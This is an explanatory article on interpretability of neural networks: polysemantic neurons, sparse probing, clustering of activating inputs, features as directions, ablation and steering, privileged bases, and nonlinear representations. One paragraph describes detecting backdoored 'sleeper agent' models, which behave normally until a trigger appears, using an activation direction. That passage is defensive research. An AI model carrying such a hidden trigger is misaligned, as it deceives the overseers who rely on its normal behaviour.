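Whether a neuron is polysemantic is a separate question from whether a property is encoded by one neuron or by many. People often confuse the two because the same network can show both. InceptionV1 has a car neuron that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found no equally pure car neuron. Instead, the network encodes cars across several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The car property is therefore spread across neurons, and those neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both dogs and cars.

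A property can also be spread over several monosemantic neurons, each of which can still have a simple label. For example, a large model can have separate neurons for different uses of capital letters.

Goh and colleagues report that CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognizes with combinations of neurons, rather than a separate neuron for each person. For example, the Trump neuron helps represent Pence. Sometimes nobody knows how the encoding works. CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no neat combination of neurons such as "California" plus "city".

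### Sparse probes, 2023

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for these arrangements in seven of EleutherAI's Pythia language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Their work is now dated, and later research, such as that of Arora and colleagues, gives a more favorable picture of neurons. But the 2023 study has some of the clearest examples of each arrangement, and it shows how easily a researcher can mistake one for another.

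The method, called sparse probing, starts with a property and a set of texts labelled for it. The researchers trained a linear classifier that took at most k neurons from one layer as input. They kept only the neurons with the largest weights, retrained the classifier on those, and repeated this, reducing k from 256 to 1. They did this for over 100 properties, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

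They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe that flags all 100 French texts in a collection, along with 100 texts in other languages, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67.

If one neuron does about as well as 256, the property may have a dedicated neuron. If the score falls steadily as fewer neurons are used, several neurons probably carry the information. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property. The encoding of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated with model size, while the encoding of parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models had the most concentrated encoding.

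The best candidates for dedicated neurons responded to the general context of a passage. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French, for the programming language Go and for US patent documents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron fired on it only in Go code. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text in the matching context and barely affected its predictions in other contexts. Setting a single neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons), but by only 0.2% in the largest (about 524,000).

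Even so, Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved any neuron monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no reasonable sample of text would include it.

The researchers probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different together than apart. Many single neurons separated a compound word almost perfectly from other phrases that shared one of its words. On a broader collection of text, however, the same neurons fired on a great variety of unrelated phrases, so labeling one a "prime factors" neuron would have been wrong. For one of these neurons, 16 of the top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a label based on its top examples would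 also have been wrong.

The model can still recover the phrase by using several such neurons together. Suppose three neurons each output 3 on "social security" and 5 on some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. No single neuron can identify "social security", because each activates more strongly on other phrases, but their sum can, because it is 9 on "social security" and at most 5 on anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons that behave much like this, and their sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations observed.

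A probe can score well with several neurons and poorly with one even without this kind of overlap. Each neuron could cover part of a broad property, as with capital letters. Or the property could be a combination of simpler ones. A probe for living female footballers might need one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays football", each with a clear meaning.

A high score for a single neuron can also be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but these titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen comparison tokens to affect the score.

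### Clustering a neuron's top images

Sparse probing starts from a property the researcher has thought of. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) instead starts from the neuron and examines whether the images that activate it most fall into separate groups. Gupta and Kumar apply their Polysemanticity Index to the filters, or channels, of the image classifier ResNet-50.

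For each channel, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most. CLIP turns each patch into a vector, so that patches with similar content get similar vectors. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the 50 vectors into two to five groups. The index combines three scores for the resulting groups.

The first score, S, measures how well separated the groups are. If a is a patch's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the patch scores

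(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, this is 0.6. S is the average over all patches, and the number of groups is chosen to make S as high as possible. The second score, Q, measures how closely the groups match the labels of the images the patches came from, such as dog breeds or types of vehicle. It runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. For the third score, D, CLIP compares the average vector of each group with 1,602 short text descriptions. D is the gap between the best and second-best matches, averaged over the groups, so it is high when one description fits each group clearly better than the others.

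Any set of patches would get some score by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore compute each score on 20 randomized versions of the data as well, and calibrate the real score against them:

calibrated score = sigmoid((real score − random average) / standard deviation of the random scores)

Calibration converts a chance-level score to 0.5. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores, so it is 0.125 for a channel at chance on all three and approaches 1 for one far above chance on all three. A channel two standard deviations above chance on each would have an index of about 0.68.

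A randomly chosen real channel in the last stage of ResNet-50 has a 98.7% chance of scoring above a randomized one, compared with 94.0% in the stage before. The patches for one high-scoring channel fall into two groups of similar size, one showing column-like structures and the other foliage. A lower-scoring channel fires consistently on dogs' faces.

Gupta and Kumar say that they produce the random baseline for S by rotating the vectors. Rotation does not change the distances between the vectors, and S depends only on those distances, so a rotated set should score the same as the original, apart from small variations in the clustering algorithm. Yet they report that S alone perfectly separates real channels from randomized ones in the last stage. Either they used a different baseline from the one they describe, or the result is wrong.

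Even a high index would not show that a neuron is polysemantic. The algorithm always looks for at least two groups, and none of the three scores measures whether the groups are unrelated. The neuron for balls could have a very high index, since golf balls and footballs can form separate groups with different labels and clear names. D measures whether each group has a clear name, not whether the names differ.

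The same doubt affects the main finding, that the last stage is more polysemantic than the one before. Q and D favor channels that respond to things with names, and the earlier stage has more channels for textures and simple patterns, so it may score lower for that reason alone. The rankings are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 30 patches per channel instead of 50, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.41. Swapping the text model behind D gave a correlation of about 0.21 between the old and new D scores.

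Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the patch of an image that activated the channel most. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on a scale relative to the channel's typical range, while a patch from the channel's other group lowered it. This shows that the difference between the groups affects the channel's activation, but the drop is odd for a channel that supposedly responds to either kind of patch. Perhaps a patch of foliage activates the channel less when the rest of the image shows columns.

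### Clustering descriptions of a neuron

*NeuronScope* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The researchers collected texts that strongly activate a neuron, and GPT-4o wrote several general descriptions of what activates it. GPT-4o then split these into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm grouped conditions with similar meanings, and the number of groups became the neuron's number of "semantic modes". For each group, GPT-4o rewrote one representative condition in up to five rounds. In each round it proposed eight versions, and a simulator picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activations.

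The average number of modes per neuron, across four layers of each model, was:

| Model | Modes per neuron |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.48 to 5.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.22 to 2.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.26 to 2.42 |

Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, the correlation rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

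The rewriting seems useful, but the counts are weak evidence of polysemanticity. The algorithm groups GPT-4o's sentences rather than the texts or the activations, so a neuron can gain modes because GPT-4o described the same behavior in several ways. The final list for one Llama neuron has six modes, including isolated symbols such as "#", the "#" that begins a Python comment, the start of a comment line, faulty code and unfinished code. A programmer might well group most of these into one or two modes. In one of the three original descriptions, the neuron responds to words about calculation, but calculation appears in none of the six modes.

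Another neuron in the same layer has three modes: familiar words with altered letters, strings with no recognizable base word, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. The label "oddly spelled words" would cover nearly all of these. The averages also don't describe typical neurons, because the researchers studied the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often.

### Clusters and what the network does with them

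Both methods group the inputs that strongly activate a neuron, or descriptions of those inputs. Researchers can use the groups to see that one short label will probably miss something and to decide what else to test, but not to determine how many functions the neuron has. An MLP neuron has only one output vector, so inputs from two groups that activate it equally lead it to make the same contribution to the layer's output. Later layers might treat both groups as signs of the same thing, as CLIP seems to do with piggy banks and dollar signs, or they might use other neurons to distinguish them.

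*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* measures how each neuron affects CLIP's final output through later attention layers. For any one neuron, this effect is significant on fewer than 2% of images. Because CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, the researchers could describe each neuron's effect in words. They often found unrelated concepts together, such as ships and cars, so the neuron mixes concepts in what it contributes to the output, and not only in its top images. The researchers then used these mixtures to mass-produce images that CLIP misclassifies.

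Bu and Gandelsman (2025) divide each neuron's effect further, by attention head. They analyzed every neuron-head pair in a version of CLIP whose last layer has several attention heads, each of which processes the neurons' output separately. Only a small share of the pairs contributed significantly to the output. In some of them, the neuron's effect through that head corresponded to a narrower concept than the neuron as a whole, although the pair could still be polysemantic.

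## A property as a direction in activation space

If a neuron fires on both citations and dialogue, we can't tell from that neuron alone which one a text contains. The network may still distinguish them through other neurons in the same layer that respond differently to the two. To check, we have to look at the layer's whole activation vector, written *a* here, instead of one entry at a time.

The simplest way for a layer to encode a property in the whole vector is as a direction. A direction d is a list of numbers, one per neuron, whose squares add up to 1. Two operations go with it:

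- Reading: the strength of the property is the dot product d · a.
- Writing: to make the property stronger by an amount s, replace a with a + s × d.

A single neuron is a special case of a direction. Projecting the activation vector onto (1, 0, 0, …) gives the first neuron's activation, so a search for directions can still find a single neuron.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Only this combination of features has to be linear. Detecting that a text is about baseball may take a lot of nonlinear computation in earlier layers. A well-known example of features as directions comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Taking the vector for "king",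 subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", so roughly the same direction separates "man" from "woman" and "king" from "queen".

### Two properties, two mixed neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations can be negative, as they can in gated MLP layers. Text about baseball gives the activations (0.6, 0.8), and text with citations gives (0.8, −0.6). Neuron 1 fires on both. But the direction (0.6, 0.8) separates them perfectly:

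baseball: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

citations: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0

The direction (0.8, −0.6) does the same for citations. If the layer is linear, the readings also stay correct when the properties are weak or occur together:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Baseball reading | Citation reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Citations | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseball at half strength | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
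| Both | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither neuron could do this alone. An activation of 0.6 in neuron 1 could mean that the text is about baseball or that it contains citations at three quarters of full strength. Neuron 2 is positive for baseball and negative for citations, so a text with both properties activates it less than a text only weakly about baseball.

The mixing need not cause the rest of the network any trouble. Suppose neuron 1 has the output vector (0.6, 0.8) and neuron 2 has (0.8, −0.6). On baseball text the layer then adds to the residual stream

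0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1, 0)

and on citation text it adds (0, 1). Later layers therefore receive two clean signals from two neurons that nobody could label with one word.

This layer encodes two properties in two dimensions, so each property could have had its own neuron. A mixed neuron is therefore not proof of superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. Researchers often use superposition to explain polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues also say that polysemantic neurons in real models are not proof of it.

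### Finding a direction from labelled texts

In a real network, researchers don't know a property's direction in advance, so they estimate it from texts with and without the property. They run both groups through the network and record each text's activation vector at a chosen layer and token, often the last token.

The simplest estimate is the difference of means, which is the average of the first group's vectors minus the average of the second group's, scaled to length 1. If the comparison texts in the example have neither property and their vectors average (0, 0), the difference is (0.6, 0.8), the direction we wanted.

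The result depends on the comparison group. If we had compared baseball texts with citation texts, the difference would have been (−0.2, 1.4), or about (−0.14, 0.99) after scaling. The reading along this direction is 0.71 for baseball, −0.71 for citations and 0 for a text with both. The direction encodes "baseball rather than citations", and someone who called it the baseball direction would conclude that a baseball article with footnotes isn't about baseball. The two groups should differ in the property of interest and as little else as possible, for the same reason that ten similar match reports aren't enough to label a neuron.

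The second common method is to train a linear probe. The probe computes

p = sigmoid(w · a + b)

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 on texts with the property and close to 0 on the others. Researchers then measure how often the probe is right on texts it was not trained on. Scaled to length 1, w is a direction.

The difference of means and a probe can give different directions even when both detect the property. Suppose neuron 1 outputs the strength of the property plus a disturbance, such as an effect of the text's length, and neuron 2 outputs only the disturbance. The difference of means is (1, 0), because the property changes only neuron 1. A probe subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the disturbance, so its direction is proportional to (1, −1). This direction detects the property more accurately, but it describes the property's effect on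 the activations less accurately because it gives a large weight to neuron 2, which the property doesn't affect.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used probes and difference-based vectors to sort a language model's failures on medical tasks into three kinds. The two methods produced different directions but were about equally accurate, at 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with about 35% for a random control, so accuracy wasn't enough to choose which direction to intervene on.

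For some purposes, it is enough that a direction detects a property reliably. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers found a direction by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on two sets of short exchanges, one in which the assistant says "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says "no". Readings along this direction distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with a score of over 99%, where 50% would be chance, even though the exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

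### Whether the network uses the information

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the network uses it. Suppose we add a third neuron to the example. It outputs 1 on baseball text and 0 otherwise, and its output vector is all zeros. A probe on this neuron would be right every time, but removing the neuron wouldn't change the network's behavior, because it adds nothing to the residual stream.

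Real activations can contain leftovers of this kind from earlier processing. A probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. For example, word frequency varies by part of speech, so a probe for part of speech could be detecting word frequency instead.

A probe can score well by memorising its labels, even if the activations don't represent the property. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, as Barez and colleagues describe. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its high score mainly reflects its ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity.

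To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In ablation, they remove the component along the direction:

a becomes a − (d · a) × d

For the text with both properties, removing the baseball direction turns (1.4, 0.2) into (0.8, −0.6), the vector for citations alone. Setting neuron 1 to zero instead would leave (0, 0.2) and make both readings wrong. If the network gets worse at something after the ablation, the removed information probably contributed to it. If nothing changes, the network may still use the property, because it may have another copy of the information elsewhere.

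In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction d to the activation vector a, which becomes a + s × d. With s = 1, adding the baseball direction to the citation vector gives (1.4, 0.2), the vector for a text with both properties.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, applied both interventions to the language in which a model answers, using seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, Srivastav computed the directions along which activations varied most across translated sentence pairs, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The steering strength was a multiple of the average distance between the languages along that direction. In the model Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English towards Chinese at layer 18 and strength 5 produced text in which 99.4% of characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same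 size. Steering from Chinese towards English left 0.1% Chinese characters, compared with 86.6% for the random control.

The random control matters because any large enough push will change a model's output somehow. Only the language direction changed the language. But a strength of 5 moves the activations by five times the typical difference between English and Chinese, so the experiment shows that the direction can control the output language, but not that it normally does. Strong steering in late layers also often made the models repeat themselves or produce broken text.

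Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the information a probe can detect with the information a model uses. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging whether statements were true or false, and studied a truth probe developed by earlier researchers. The probe's direction as a whole was already known to affect behaviour. They broke this direction into parts using 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one.

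The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated several groups of features:

- Features near the top of both lists: 13% of answers flipped with 16 features, and 27% with 54.
- The same number from the probe's list only: 6% flipped.
- Random features: 1% flipped.

The probe's reading depended more on the probe-only features than on the shared ones, the opposite of the pattern for the answer. Removing the probe-only features shifted the reading by 24%, while removing the shared ones shifted it by 5%.

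Part of this gap comes from how Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features. A feature can align well with the probe but be inactive on nearly every statement, and ablating an inactive feature removes nothing. When they chose 16 features by a method that took activity into account, ablation flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features best aligned with the probe. The shared features also had an advantage because the researchers had picked them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. Ablating 16 shared features did not make the answers more accurate. Among 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True".

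### Why some axes are arbitrary

If properties correspond to directions, whether the neuron axes deserve special attention depends on what the network does with the activations next.

Return to the two-neuron layer, and suppose first that its activations go straight into the weights of the next layer, with no nonlinearity in between. Rotate the activation space by about 37 degrees. The vector for citations moves from (0.8, −0.6) to (1, 0), and the vector for baseball moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). If a unit in the next layer read baseball with the weights (0.6, 0.8), rotate those too, and they become (0, 1). The unit's output is the same as before on every input, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged:

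(Rw) · (Ra) = w · a

where R is the rotation. We now have two networks that compute the same function. In one of them each coordinate has a clean label, and in the other both coordinates are mixed. No test of the network's behaviour could tell us which set of axes is the right one, so a single coordinate has no special claim to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues make the argument for any invertible linear transformation, not only rotations, provided that the following weights undo it.

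A ReLU after the layer removes this freedom because it sets negative values to zero on each axis separately. It leaves the rotated network's vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), unchanged because they contain no negative numbers. In the original network, it changes the citation vector from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.8, 0). The projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is now 0.48 for citations instead of 0, and neuron 2 responds only to baseball instead of to both kinds of text. We could still reorder the neurons, or double one neuron's activation and halve its output vector, but we could no longer rotate the axes without changing the function the network computes.

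An MLP layer's neurons therefore form a privileged basis, whether the layer is gated or uses ReLU, but Elhage and colleagues stress that features often don't align with individual neurons.

The transformer's design gives the residual stream no such basis, since layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices. A normalization step usually rescales the vector before a layer reads it, but in the common version, RMSNorm, this step depends on the vector's overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. *ARO* (2026) explains that the model computes exactly the same function if the same rotation is applied to all the matrices that touch the stream, from the token embedding to the final output.

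In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated the residual stream of a trained language model with 200 million parameters and adjusted the model's matrices to match. The prediction error was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by far less than it varies between models trained from different random starting points.

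Yet the coordinates of real residual streams don't look arbitrary. In a typical layer of a similar model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extremely large values. If features pointed in random directions, each one would be spread thinly over all the coordinates, and no coordinate would stand out. Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalization as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They mainly suspected Adam, the optimizer that trained the model. Adam rescales each weight's update using that weight's past gradients, so its path depends on the axes used to describe the weights. Plain gradient descent doesn't have this dependence because it moves the weights along the slope of the error.

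In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. They measured how far a few coordinates dominate the rest using excess kurtosis, which is 0 when the values follow a bell curve. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with the second method. This is convincing for a model of that size, but nobody trains large language models with the second method, which needed about 16 times as many steps here.

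The solution Adam finds can depend on the choice of axes, but that doesn't make those axes meaningful. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studied a small problem in which the optimizer has to recover a hidden matrix. Rotating the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while gradient descent's solution stayed the same up to rounding. But on average, Adam's answers were about as good with the original axes as with the rotated ones.

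The function of an MLP layer depends on its neuron axes. If the axes of the residual stream are special, that is mostly because of how the model was trained, so researchers interpreting the stream have more reason to look for directions than to label its coordinates one at a time.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture, trained from different initial weights, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If that is right, a steering direction from one model will generally fail in another until someone works out the rotation between them. The hypothesis is probably too strong, because there is evidence that similar response patterns recur along single coordinates in independently trained models.

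### How language models encode grammatical number

An English speaker who reads "The men in the park" knows that the next word could be "are" but not "is". Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how language models make this distinction, mainly in Pythia-70m, a small six-layer model. They got their directions from sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, and then used labelled sentences to identify which of the learned features related to grammatical number.

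The sentences came in pairs that differed only in the subject, such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". To measure the model's choice of verb, Solinsky and Pakhomov compared the probabilities of singular and plural forms for 367 verbs, giving more weight to verbs the model was likely to use. A single pair such as "is" and "are" would not have been enough, because a feature that affects it might relate to tense instead of number.

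They first looked for features whose values on singular and plural sentences hardly overlapped. This is the same kind of evidence as a probe gives, and many of these features turned out to have no effect on the verb. The second test was an intervention. They ran a plural sentence through the model but gave one feature the value it had in the matching singular sentence, and then did the reverse. The strength of the feature is the share of the gap between the two sentences that the swap closes:

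strength = (preference after the swap − preference before it) / (preference in the other sentence − preference before it)

Suppose the preference for singular verbs is −1 in the plural sentence and 2 in the singular one. If the swap raises the plural sentence's preference to 0.5, the strength is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

For two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B, Solinsky and Pakhomov searched the token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before any layer has processed it. This table gives the strength of one leading embedding feature in each model, first for making a plural sentence singular and then for the reverse:

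| Sentence up to the verb | Pythia-70m | Gemma-2-2b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The men in the park" | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| "The men that the dog sees" | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| "The man that the dogs" | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In the last row, the verb has to agree with "dogs", so the swap was made on that noun. A value above 1 means the swap overshot.

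These are large effects for one direction on one token. Nearly all the embedding features that mattered were high on plural nouns and low on singular ones, and only one across the three models did the reverse. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default, as linguists have proposed for human languages. In Pythia, a feature near the output favours singular verbs unless a plural noun suppresses it. The strengths of the effects support this conclusion less consistently, since removing the plural marking worked better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma but not in Llama.

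When the noun is the last word before the verb, the information is already at the token where the model predicts the verb. Otherwise attention layers copy it there, either directly from the subject or through the token after the subject, such as "that". The second route explains a typical mistake. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the model has already copied the plural marking from "lawyers" onto every later word of the clause. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the copied feature from the last token of such sentences, the model's preference for singular verbs increased.

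Steering, like probing, can mislead about which features a model uses. Setting one feature to a high value on the last token of "The men that the dog sees" strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. But when the model processed such sentences normally, the feature followed the grammatical number of "dog", not "men", so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with its subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore also required a feature to take clearly different values in the right situations without intervention.

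Their method did not explain how an attention layer selects the subject from the earlier words. They looked for features that control this choice in one important attention head. Removing a single feature weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half in 11.0% of cases, compared with 11.6% for removing a random direction, so the learned features did no better than random ones.

The study also complicates the idea of one direction per property. For "The men that the dog sees", eight embedding features in Pythia had a strength of at least 0.2 for making the sentence singular. Their strengths add up to 3.6, so they can't be separate shares of a single effect. Some of the features probably overlap or duplicate one another, as Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge. Others differ in meaning. One is highest on words for people, such as "women" and "farmers", and another is highest mostly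 on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets". The larger models had fewer such features, and the same one was dominant in all three kinds of sentence.

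## When a property is not a single direction

In the two-neuron layer that separated baseball from citations, each property had its own direction because we chose the numbers that way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, trained networks also encode properties as directions in activation space. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form of this hypothesis, in which some properties are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are.

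The weak form is well supported, for example by the directions found for grammatical number and for the language of an answer. The strong form matters more to anyone checking a model for dangerous behavior, because probes, steering and most other current methods rely on directions and could miss properties that a network encodes in another way.

The usual definition of a linear representation also contains more than one claim. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah writes that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah co-wrote, ran two claims together: that each feature has only one dimension, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second much deeper and splits it into two assumptions:

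- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the network adds up their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: the length of a feature's vector expresses how strongly the feature is present, or how confident the model is that it is.

The two-neuron layer followed both assumptions. Real networks depart from them in several ways, and some departures matter far more than others.

### Days of the week on a circle

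Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features with more than one dimension. They grouped similar directions found by sparse autoencoders and examined the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lay on a circle in calendar order, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

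Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Day number k is then at

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), then projecting them onto the direction (1, 0) gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. These readings identify Monday well but don't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. A slightly tilted direction would give every day a different reading, but not in calendar order, because projecting a circle onto a line mixes the days from its two halves. Encoding the whole cycle therefore requires a plane.

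A plane could also contain two ordinary features, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes this case. They call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as separate directions for dog breeds would be. The circles do fairly well on scores based on this definition, ranking 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 directions.

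The models also use the plane. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B completed 29. Engels and colleagues replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. This does not show that the models calculate by moving around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work in which a model encodes cyclic concepts as circles but does not use the circles to calculate.

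The circles are a mild exception to the linear representation hypothesis because they contradict only its claim that features are one-dimensional. "Monday" still has a direction, from the center of the circle to Monday's point, and a probe for Monday can find it. Olah expects that most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change.

These features may be an even milder exception than they first seemed. Olah suggested that if "midnight on Tuesday" fell between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be evidence for a truly continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found that adding "very early" or "very late" to a day moved it towards its neighbors in Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very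 rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour also barely changed, by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, made the predicted hour up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

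Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gap either. As the two days became more evenly balanced, activations moved towards the center along one day's spoke. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the center than when the prompt specified one day.

This fits the idea that intensity is scaling, since the vector is shorter when the day is less certain. It fits the idea that composition is addition less well, because half of Monday's vector plus half of Tuesday's would lie midway between the two spokes. Addition does describe the effect of context, though, since the preceding words in ordinary web text mostly shifted all seven days together. The weekday plane therefore looks more like seven directions arranged in a circle than like one continuous feature. Weekdays are discrete, so this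 may not hold for a continuous property like color.

### Position stored as length

A stronger exception comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep what they remember in a single state vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. Even the smallest, with a state of 48 numbers, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

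The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for the first token, another for the second and so on. To test this, they trained an intervention that replaced the contents of chosen subspaces with those from another sequence, then checked whether the network repeated the correspondingly altered sequence. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighboring tokens, and finally a code based on length. The success rates were:

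| Size of state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Length for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A simplified version of the length code has two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The network multiplies the first token's vector by 1, the second's by 0.1 and the third's by 0.01, and adds them up. The sequence b, a, a becomes

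(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (0.11, 1)

The largest component is b, so the network outputs b and subtracts it, leaving (0.11, 0). It then outputs a and subtracts 0.1 × (1, 0), leaving (0.01, 0), which represents the last a. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

In this code, token a has the same direction in every position. The length of its vector shows its position in the sequence rather than how strongly it is present. No fixed direction isolates the third token, just as multiplying a number by a constant can't extract its second decimal digit. On the 64-number networks, even nonlinear probes failed when they had to output the whole sequence at once. A probe designed to remove one token at a time was about 98% accurate.

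*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the claim that a network embeds its features linearly from the claim that a linear decoder can recover them. In the onion code, the state vector is a sum of token vectors, so the embedding is linear, but a linear decoder can't recover the tokens.

Small networks probably learn the onion code to save space. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many to keep well apart in a state of 64 numbers, while the onion code needs only 30 directions. The length-based intervention also worked on the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence that small networks use the onion code is stronger because the linear interventions failed on them. Their gates, which control how much of each new token enters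 the state, also closed gradually and all together, as the onion code requires.

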